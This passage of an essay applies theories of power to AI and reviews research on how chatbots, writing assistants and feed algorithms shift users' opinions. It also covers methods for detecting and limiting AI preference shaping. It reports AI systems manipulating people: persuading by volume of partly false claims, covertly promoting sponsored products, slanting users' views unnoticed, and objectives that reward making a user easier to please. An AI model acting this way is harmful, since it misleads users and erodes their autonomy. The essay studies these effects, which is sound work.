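The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that people who design AI systems exercise power over those who use them. On his definition, A has power over B if A can significantly affect B's interests, options, or beliefs and desires, and B cannot do the same to A. The designers of a search engine, for example, must decide which results to put first. People disagree about which information matters, so no order is neutral, and the designers shape what users come to believe and want even if they don't intend to.

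Lazar measures this power by how much A can affect each person, how many of that person's choices A can affect, and how many people A can reach. A small effect on each person can add up. In an election where ten million voters split evenly, switching one voter in 200 would produce a margin of 100,000 votes.

He also thinks a system may itself exercise power when its behaviour comes from its own learning and nobody effectively controls it, and he considers chatbots fairly clear cases. The company can still be responsible for effects it could have discovered, like the drug company in Lukes's example, and a company that constantly tests its product on users is unusually well placed to discover them.

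Lazar's notion of power is wider than Lukes's third dimension. He counts it as power when Alice changes Bob's mind by showing him evidence, whereas Lukes answered "yes and no" to whether such persuasion is power. Lazar's objections don't depend on harm, because he thinks that one person's power over another always raises a presumptive complaint on behalf of freedom, equality and collective self-determination. Good results may outweigh the complaint, but only proper procedures and authority can fully answer it. So he could object to a feed that left its users better informed if they had no say in how it worked. He doesn't need to identify their real interests to do this, but his argument also cannot show that anyone's wants are not their own.

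Lazar claims that ranking posts by engagement has spread radicalising misinformation and shaped people's beliefs and desires in deeply harmful ways. This claim needs evidence, and experiments on feeds support it only in part.

### Persuasion by conversation

The best measurements of AI influence come from conversations in which researchers told a system to change someone's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

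The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching that let them see what the AI would have said in their place, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

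The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. Without that limit, it answered almost instantly with about 294 words, whereas a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent, so the number of claims seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of their partner's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether they thought the partner had made things up.

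In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing what happens when developers reward a system for changing people. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They trained another model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, had a chatbot draft at least twelve replies at every turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. This made openly available models about 2.3 points more persuasive.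 Instructing a model to pack its messages with facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Where these techniques increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy.

This shows that selecting replies for their effect on the user works. But the team rewarded persuasion directly, and a company that rewards engagement or approval may get much less persuasion.

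Giving the models information about the user made them only slightly more persuasive, adding less than half a point on average. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts this with work by Sandra Matz and colleagues, who found in 2024 that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. The two results conflict, but the larger study gives more reason to worry about people facing a large volume of claims than about AI systems using information about their weaknesses.

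### Real conversations with a chatbot

Experiments show what AI systems can do when researchers instruct them to persuade, but Sharma and colleagues looked at what happens without such instructions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, other versions of Claude read and classified the conversations, and the researchers checked a sample of the classifications against human judgements.

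They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions do not fit her values. By values they mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences. In their example, someone believes that a forest matters, but a conversation with an AI assistant pushes her, without her noticing, to put economic needs first. Her value judgement is inauthentic even though her factual beliefs are accurate.

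A person's deep principles are rarely visible in a transcript, so the researchers mostly counted conversations with the potential to distort them, meaning those in which the user handed moral questions over to the assistant. They rated this potential moderate when a user regularly asked for verdicts such as whether she was a good person, and severe when she trusted nobody else's ethical guidance. Such deference is easier to observe than distorted values, but it doesn't show that a user's values are distorted. Someone who takes every moral question to a priest would meet the same description, and the researchers say that deference need not be disempowering.

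About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) could seriously distort a user's beliefs, and severe cases were rarer still for value judgements and for actions. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,000, a user had apparently adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, and in about one in 5,600 a user had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". This reaction is close to what Christman means by alienation. The researchers found no one in this sample whose value judgements had demonstrably changed, but this is weak evidence that none had, because they could detect a change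 only if the user noticed it and said so in the same conversation.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, or made judgements they did not recognise as their own, received a much smaller share. The classifiers often identified these cases by the user's regret, which partly explains the low ratings. But the ratings suggest that people may approve of a conversation that misleads them as long as they don't realise it.

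This could matter if developers train chatbots on such ratings. The researchers tested this possibility with 360 invented prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over someone's judgement. They had Claude write 32 answers to each prompt, then picked the best using the kind of model that developers train on human judgements. Choosing answers this way did not reduce the share of disempowering answers or increase it much, so the danger suggested by the raw ratings did not clearly carry over to this step of training.

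### Writing with a slanted assistant

The experiments on writing assistants began with Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side, and 500 judges then assessed the opinions in the posts. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

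People may have agreed with the assistant in the post only because accepting a suggestion is less work than typing, but their later answers are harder to explain that way. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed up on those answers in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two experiments on 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether people with felony convictions should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's, and most noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks earlier, and a control group's opinions did not shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

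The assistant influenced participants more than reading the same suggestions as text did, which suggests that part of the effect comes from using the words oneself. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce it. If that holds outside the laboratory, a warning label on the assistant would do little to reduce the bias in its users.

### Feeds and search results

Search engines can shift stated opinions through ranking alone. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, researchers showed people results that favoured either the view that people are born gay or the view that they choose to be. Before the search, 135 people in the two groups held the view that their results favoured, and afterwards 159 did. Each group moved about one point towards the favoured view on an 11-point scale.

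The largest experiments on social media feeds found almost no change in people's political attitudes. In the autumn of 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Over three months, people with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change. In a related experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues showed Facebook users about a third fewer posts from like-minded sources and also found no effect on their attitudes.

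These results count against the idea that an engagement-driven feed continuously produces extreme opinions, but they are less decisive than their size suggests, because participants had used the algorithmic feed for years before the researchers removed it. The comparison may also have missed what the feed did at other times, because Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced unreliable news in its standard feed, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

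In a later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, reported in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from newest-first to algorithmic used X more and became more conservative in some of their opinions, including those on which policy issues should come first, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way did not move back by a comparable amount. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

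The researchers attribute the difference to what users did while the algorithm was on. It promoted conservative posts, and some users began to follow conservative activists. The newest-first feed shows posts from accounts a person follows, so the activists' posts stayed in it after the algorithm was turned off. This explanation seems the most plausible, and it may also apply to Meta's results. Researchers cannot detect an algorithm's past effects by turning it off if those effects persist in the list of accounts a person has chosen to follow.

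### Beliefs, opinions and basic wants

A resident of the mill town who reads that soot is harmless may believe it and tell a researcher that she opposes smoke controls, though she may want healthy lungs as much as before. Lukes's third dimension covers both beliefs and wants, but the difference matters because correcting the facts may restore her old opinion if only her beliefs have changed, but would do little if her wants have changed.

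| Evidence | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations on policy (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Stated opinion | Fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months |
| Conversations on policy (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Stated opinion | 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after one month |
| Conversations on giving (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | How much people gave away | Undetectable after four and a half months |
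| Real chats with Claude (Sharma and colleagues) | Beliefs and actions, in rare cases | Unknown, since the researchers saw single conversations |
| Writing assistants | Stated opinion | Unknown, since the surveys followed the writing task |
| Feed on X | Some political opinions, and whom people followed | Over the seven weeks, and the new follows outlasted the algorithm |
| Feeds on Facebook and Instagram | No measurable change in attitudes | |

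An unplanned follow-up to the 2026 persuasion experiments reached 2,782 people. Most of the AI's effect had faded, but it was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect was not. The participants had only one conversation, or a few on different issues, whereas the residents of the mill town read their newspaper for forty years. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether daily conversations with a chatbot would sustain an effect or add to it.

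*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and points out that people often keep a goal while changing the means. Many of the measured changes could be changes of means. Somebody who comes to support a housing policy after hearing thirty facts about it may have wanted affordable homes all along. A donor who learned what her 50 pence could pay for may already have wanted to help children. The X experiment comes closer to showing a change in wants, since it changed which issues people put first, but their party loyalties did not change.

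Kanwal and Tran suggest that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan in a weekend, which would be a change in what the listener wants. They offer this as an illustration, not a finding. The clearest measured change in wants is still the one among people paid to leave Facebook, and even that can be interpreted in more than one way.

### Whether anyone's interests suffered

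Influence counts as power in Lukes's sense only if it also goes against people's interests or misleads them. Most of these experiments were not designed to show either. The researchers who chose the stances in the persuasion experiments had nothing to gain from them, and changing one's mind about a policy is not harmful in itself.

The persuasion experiments help show whether people were misled, because participants could not tell false claims from true ones. But accuracy varied widely between models, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. A person who believes an accurate chatbot has gained something. The donors ended up with less money, which is a loss by the crudest standard of interests, but people who give to charity are not choosing only for themselves.

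The writing experiments show influence that people did not notice, which is one feature of manipulation. To show a conflict of interests, the researchers would also need to know that participants minded being influenced, for example by telling them how the assistant worked and asking whether they still stood by their answers.

On X, at least, the company had something to gain, because the algorithm increased use of the platform and the company earns money from use. But whether the new opinions harmed users depends on whether those opinions were wrong, and an observer who says they were is taking a side in American politics, which is the kind of judgement Polsby objected to. The American students who would have paid to have everyone off TikTok are almost the opposite case, because they had a clear complaint but showed no sign of changed wants.

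The chats with Claude provide the best evidence of harm. Some users lost money or ended relationships after acting on false beliefs, and others said they regretted what they had sent. But in the conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the most common pattern was for users to look for confirmation and build on it when Claude agreed. A man who already suspected his neighbours of spying on him might have become convinced of it without a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues did not compare these users with similar people who had not used a chatbot, so they can show that some users came to harm but not how many would have avoided it without Claude.

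## Whether these tests could detect preference shaping by AI

When a company releases an assistant, it can delay access for some randomly chosen people, which would create the holdout group that Sharma and colleagues lacked.

### An invented assistant

This example and its numbers are invented. A city is considering a charge on cars that enter the centre, and 40 percent of residents support it. A company gives 1,000 randomly chosen residents an assistant whose answers about transport emphasise clean air and rarely mention what the charge would cost drivers. Another 1,000 residents have to wait for it. Six months later, 55 percent of users support the charge, compared with 40 percent of those still waiting.

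With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points, so the assistant almost certainly caused most of the 15-point difference. This is better evidence for the causal half of Lukes's claim than Gaventa or Crenson had. But it doesn't show whether the assistant misled users or taught them something true about the city's air.

To find out, the researcher invites both groups to a deliberative poll and gives them a briefing that both supporters and opponents of the charge have checked. The table shows three possible results.

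| Users' support afterwards | Holdout group's support afterwards | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 41% | Users supported the charge because they had heard only one side |
| 54% | 41% | The assistant changed what users care about, or taught them something a weekend cannot |
| 55% | 54% | The assistant led users to the view that balanced discussion produces, or the discussion had the same slant |

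If the groups end at 42 and 41 percent, users have given up nearly all the support they gained, and the remaining gap could easily be chance. The assistant's influence depended on what it left out, and users thought the missing arguments mattered. This would be good evidence that the company had shaped their preferences by misleading them. But the users will go back to the same assistant, and many may drift back to their earlier support, as the Fox viewers did when they returned to Fox.

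If the groups end at 55 and 54 percent, the holdout group has reached about the same position in a weekend that users reached in six months. The assistant still influenced users, and they could fairly complain that nobody told them about the slant. But the poll provides no evidence that the assistant led them away from what they would want after hearing both sides.

A result of 54 and 41 percent is the hardest to interpret because two different histories could produce it. In one, users took the assistant's advice on getting around the city, tried the buses and found that they could manage without a car. A briefing cannot give the holdout group that experience. In the other, the assistant mentioned children's lungs in every answer for six months, until users stopped caring much about drivers' costs. They still care little, even though they can now list those costs as accurately as anyone.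 This would be deep shaping, meaning a change in what people care about that survives correct information.

The researcher could narrow this down by testing users' knowledge. If they know less than the holdout group about buses, air quality and costs, they have probably not been learning. She could also give a third group a balanced assistant for six months. If their support also rose to 54 percent and stayed there after deliberation, the slant would not be needed to explain the result. A fourth group could use an assistant with the opposite slant. If their support fell to 25 percent and stayed there after deliberation, this would suggest that six months of repetition can fix an opinion in either direction.

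None of this helps if the groups know the same facts, have had similar experiences and still disagree about how much clean air matters. The researcher can then show that the assistant changed how users weigh the two sides, but whether users now weigh them better is a moral question.

### Asking users whether they stand by their opinions

The researcher could also tell users about the slant and ask whether they still support the charge, which is close to Christman's test.

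Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tried something similar with real choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive after the study, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among participants who used a search engine that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent picked one, about as many as chance would produce. Among those who talked to a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2 percent picked one.

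Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, so most who had wanted their book still did.

This is weak evidence that the choices were their own. The chatbot promoted books picked at random, so a different draw would have steered people to other books, and they would probably have stood by those too. The offer was also a limited test, because someone who now wished she had picked another novel could only take the dollar.

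Researchers also can't rely on users to complain. Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias, and 14.6 percent did when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its purpose. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that an AI adviser changed what people did without changing how they rated the adviser, so satisfaction ratings alone would not have revealed the effect. People who received advice personalised to their context did feel more influenced, however.

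People may also stand by an opinion because they no longer know where it came from. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) raises the concern that users adopt a chatbot's arguments and mistake them for a clearer version of their own views. If so, a resident could agree that the assistant was slanted and still believe she had reached her opinion about the charge independently.

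The test can err in the other direction too, because people dislike finding out that somebody has tried to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a campaign's chatbot was there to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.83 points. They argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They may have judged its arguments more accurately, or they may have discounted good arguments because of their source. So if support in the invented city fell from 55 to 50 percent after users learned about the slant, the researcher could not tell whether the drop came from users recovering their own opinions or from annoyance.

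### When the holdout group is exposed too

Random assignment works only if the assistant's influence stays among its users. In a city, people in the holdout group talk to users, read posts that users wrote with the assistant's help and follow local news from journalists who use it. If this raises the holdout group's support from 40 to 46 percent while users' support stays at 55, the measured gap falls from 15 points to 9, even though the assistant has changed users' opinions as much as before.

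The researcher could now miss the effect. If each group had 200 people instead of 1,000, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 10 points. She would have detected the 15-point gap, but she could not be confident that a 9-point gap was real. She may notice that support in the holdout group has risen since the release, but a smoggy summer could also explain the rise. To check, she would need a similar city where nobody has the assistant. Comparing two cities gives much weaker evidence than comparing 2,000 people, and both cities may follow the same national news.

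Once nearly everyone uses the assistant, her only evidence is that support rose from 40 to 55 percent, and anything else that happened in those months might have caused the rise. A few people will probably still refuse to use it, but they will likely differ from everyone else in other ways. Wolfinger's dilemma then returns, because there is no good comparison group left to show whether the assistant taught residents to like the charge.

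A single company's holdout group may already be unreliable, because people who cannot use its assistant can use a competitor's. If both assistants have the same slant, the two groups will hold similar opinions and the company will conclude that its product has no effect. The mill's newspaper and the town's church posed the same problem.

A staggered release preserves a comparison group for a while. If the company releases the assistant in twelve districts, one a month in random order, it can compare the first district with the last to measure the effect of eleven months of use. After that, every district has the assistant, so the company can never measure the effect of ten years of use, or of use since childhood.

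### Influence that differs from person to person

An assistant that answers each person differently may also push people in different directions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts each user's wants towards its own objectives while seeming to serve them. This is a prediction. The larger of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies found that personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, but even modest tailoring could hide influence from a researcher who compares averages.

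Suppose the assistant in the invented city persuades 150 opponents of the charge to support it and 150 supporters to oppose it. Support among the 1,000 users stays at 40 percent, the same as in the holdout group, although 300 people have changed their minds. The researcher can detect this only if she surveyed the same people before the release and counts how many switched. If 300 users switched but only 80 people in the holdout group did, the assistant had an effect. To learn whom it pushed in which direction, she would also have to know which of the users' traits it responded to.

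AI can also distort the information the test relies on. In the Texas polls, environmentalists and oil companies could correct each other's evidence because they had independent sources. If the experts, the advisory committee and the participants all prepare with the same slanted assistant, they may agree on a briefing that shares its slant. The groups could then end at 55 and 54 percent, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the assistant had led users to a considered preference. An AI moderator with the same slant would make the distortion worse.

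A simulation like Bartels's has the same weakness if the best-informed respondents are also the heaviest users of AI assistants. One precaution is to hold two deliberations and have people who work from original documents, without AI, write the briefing for one of them. If the results differ, at least one of the briefings is slanted.

### Deciding how much change to allow

Some computer scientists want developers to estimate and limit a system's effects on users' preferences before releasing it. This requires a baseline, an account of how people's preferences would develop without the system. The baseline is Lukes's relevant counterfactual in mathematical form.

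Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed to estimate the baseline from records of what people chose in the past. They train a model to infer each user's preferences from her choices, then simulate how those preferences would change under a new recommender. They don't try to define good changes. They choose some changes that they trust, which they call "safe shifts", and flag a recommender whose effects differ too much from these. Their measure of the difference is

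D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ ]

xₜ is the item the user picks at step t, uₜ is her preferences then under the recommender, and vₜ is the preferences she would have had under the safe shift. Multiplying an item by her preferences gives the value she gets from it, and E is the average over possible outcomes. For example, if a woman now values a political video at 9 but would have valued it at 2 without the recommender, watching it adds 7 to D. A cooking video that she would value at 8 either way adds nothing.

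Carroll and colleagues tried two kinds of safe shift in a user's preferences. The first is no change from her initial preferences, which they admit is crude because people change anyway. The second is the change that would occur if the recommender showed her items at random. They would prefer to know how her preferences would develop if she could see everything and choose freely, and they use random selection as a substitute.

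This is reasonable where the collection is varied, but random selection keeps any bias in it. If the mill's newspaper printed its articles in random order, its readers would still never see the report on coughs. It is also unclear how to apply the idea to a chatbot, since nobody would want one that gave random answers.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they knew. A recommender trained only to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 on users' current preferences, −0.08 on their initial ones and −1.09 on those they would have developed with random items. A recommender trained to score well on all three reached 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Its engagement was about 30 percent lower. They call this loss slight, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. They built the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, and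 they acknowledge that real people are more complicated.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked the more basic question of which preferences a system should serve when it can change them. In their model, a person's view of what the system should do depends on her state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The system influences her if her preferences develop differently than they would under an "inaction policy", in which it does nothing.

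In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he values a round without them at 10 and a round with them at −100. Once he has seen them, he values each further round of them at 100. Over three rounds, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system trained to maximise the total of the ratings he gives in each round will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objected at first.

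They compared eight objectives that a developer might choose instead or already uses.

| Preferences the system serves | Problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It may pay to make her easier to please, as with Bob |
| Those she has at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| Those she had at the start | The system may stop her changing her mind, or push her towards an ambition that will make her unhappy |
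| Those she would have had under inaction | The system cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Those she has at each moment, provided they develop as they would under inaction | The system may be able to do very little |
| Those she has now, counting only the next step | Clickbait can still pay, and the system becomes less capable |
| One set that the developer judges correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
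| All of them, acting only where every one rates the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

These objectives raise many of the same problems as the dispute about real interests. Serving the preferences a person has at the end makes her later approval decisive, which favors a system that has shaped that approval. Choosing one correct set of preferences raises the problem of who chooses, as Benton argued against Lukes. The last objective, ParetoUD, avoids that choice by requiring every version of the person to agree, but it would forbid most help that anyone at first resists. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction meets this requirement, developers should ask whether to build the system.

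They then retell Bob's story with the same numbers but a different person. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once the nudges have given her energy, she wants them. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to what happened to Bob, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable. Likewise, the researcher who finds 54 and 41 percent needs to know what the influence was, as well as how large it was and how long it lasted.

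Inaction is also hard to define for an assistant. If it refuses to answer, the user will ask a friend, a search engine or another assistant, and each would influence her differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that this baseline is hard to specify in practice, and recommend more caution where it is hardest to specify.

Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary with the setting. For example, a developer might compare an AI tutor with a human one. They would limit both the gap between a person's preferences and the baseline at any time and the sum of the gaps over the whole period. In the invented city, suppose users' support rises by 2.5 points a month for six months. The gaps at the end of each month are 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15, for a total of 52.5. If the regulator limits the sum to 40, the assistant fails.

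Suppose that the assistant's influence also raises the holdout group's support by 1 point a month, to 46 percent. The monthly gaps shrink to between 1.5 and 9 and add up to 31.5, so the same assistant passes. A rule based on a holdout group is therefore easier to pass for an assistant whose influence spreads further, and an assistant that influenced everyone equally would always pass. Averaging across users causes a similar problem, because opposite changes cancel out.

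Kanwal and Tran also require that the person ultimately approve of the outcome, and that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences. A system could shape her approval, and although the second requirement would exclude doing so through falsehoods, it might not exclude telling her some truths and omitting others. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination. A strict limit on influence would also have counted against the women's groups in Andhra Pradesh.

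*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how a person's reliance on an AI adviser can grow with use, but leaves changes in the person's preferences to future work.

### Records that earlier researchers lacked

Gaventa had to reconstruct what miners had heard, but an assistant's logs can record what each user asked, what answer she received and when. The logs make the mechanism much easier to document and may also reveal which users the assistant pushed in which direction.

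The company can also put a user's question to a version of the assistant without the slant. This tells the researcher what the user would have read, but not what they would have thought after reading it. She could show the user both answers and ask whether they still support the charge. This would test endorsement better than a general announcement that the assistant was slanted, because the user could see which arguments the slanted answer left out. The comparison works best for the first question in a conversation, since a different answer might have led the user to ask different questions afterwards.

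Researchers also need the logs more than they needed the mill's archive. Anyone could buy the mill's newspaper and see what it left out, but usually only the user and the company can see an assistant's answers. Two neighbours may get opposite advice about the charge and never find out. The company holds most of the evidence about its own influence, and it has a good reason not to publish private conversations. Sharma and colleagues partly solved this by having Claude classify the conversations, but the classifier could miss the same things as the chatbot it was checking.

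The company also decides whether there is a holdout group. If it surveys people before the release, gives them access at randomly staggered times and keeps the logs, an outside researcher can later check its claims about what the assistant did. If it keeps only the logs, she can still study those, but she cannot go back and ask people what they wanted before they started using the assistant.
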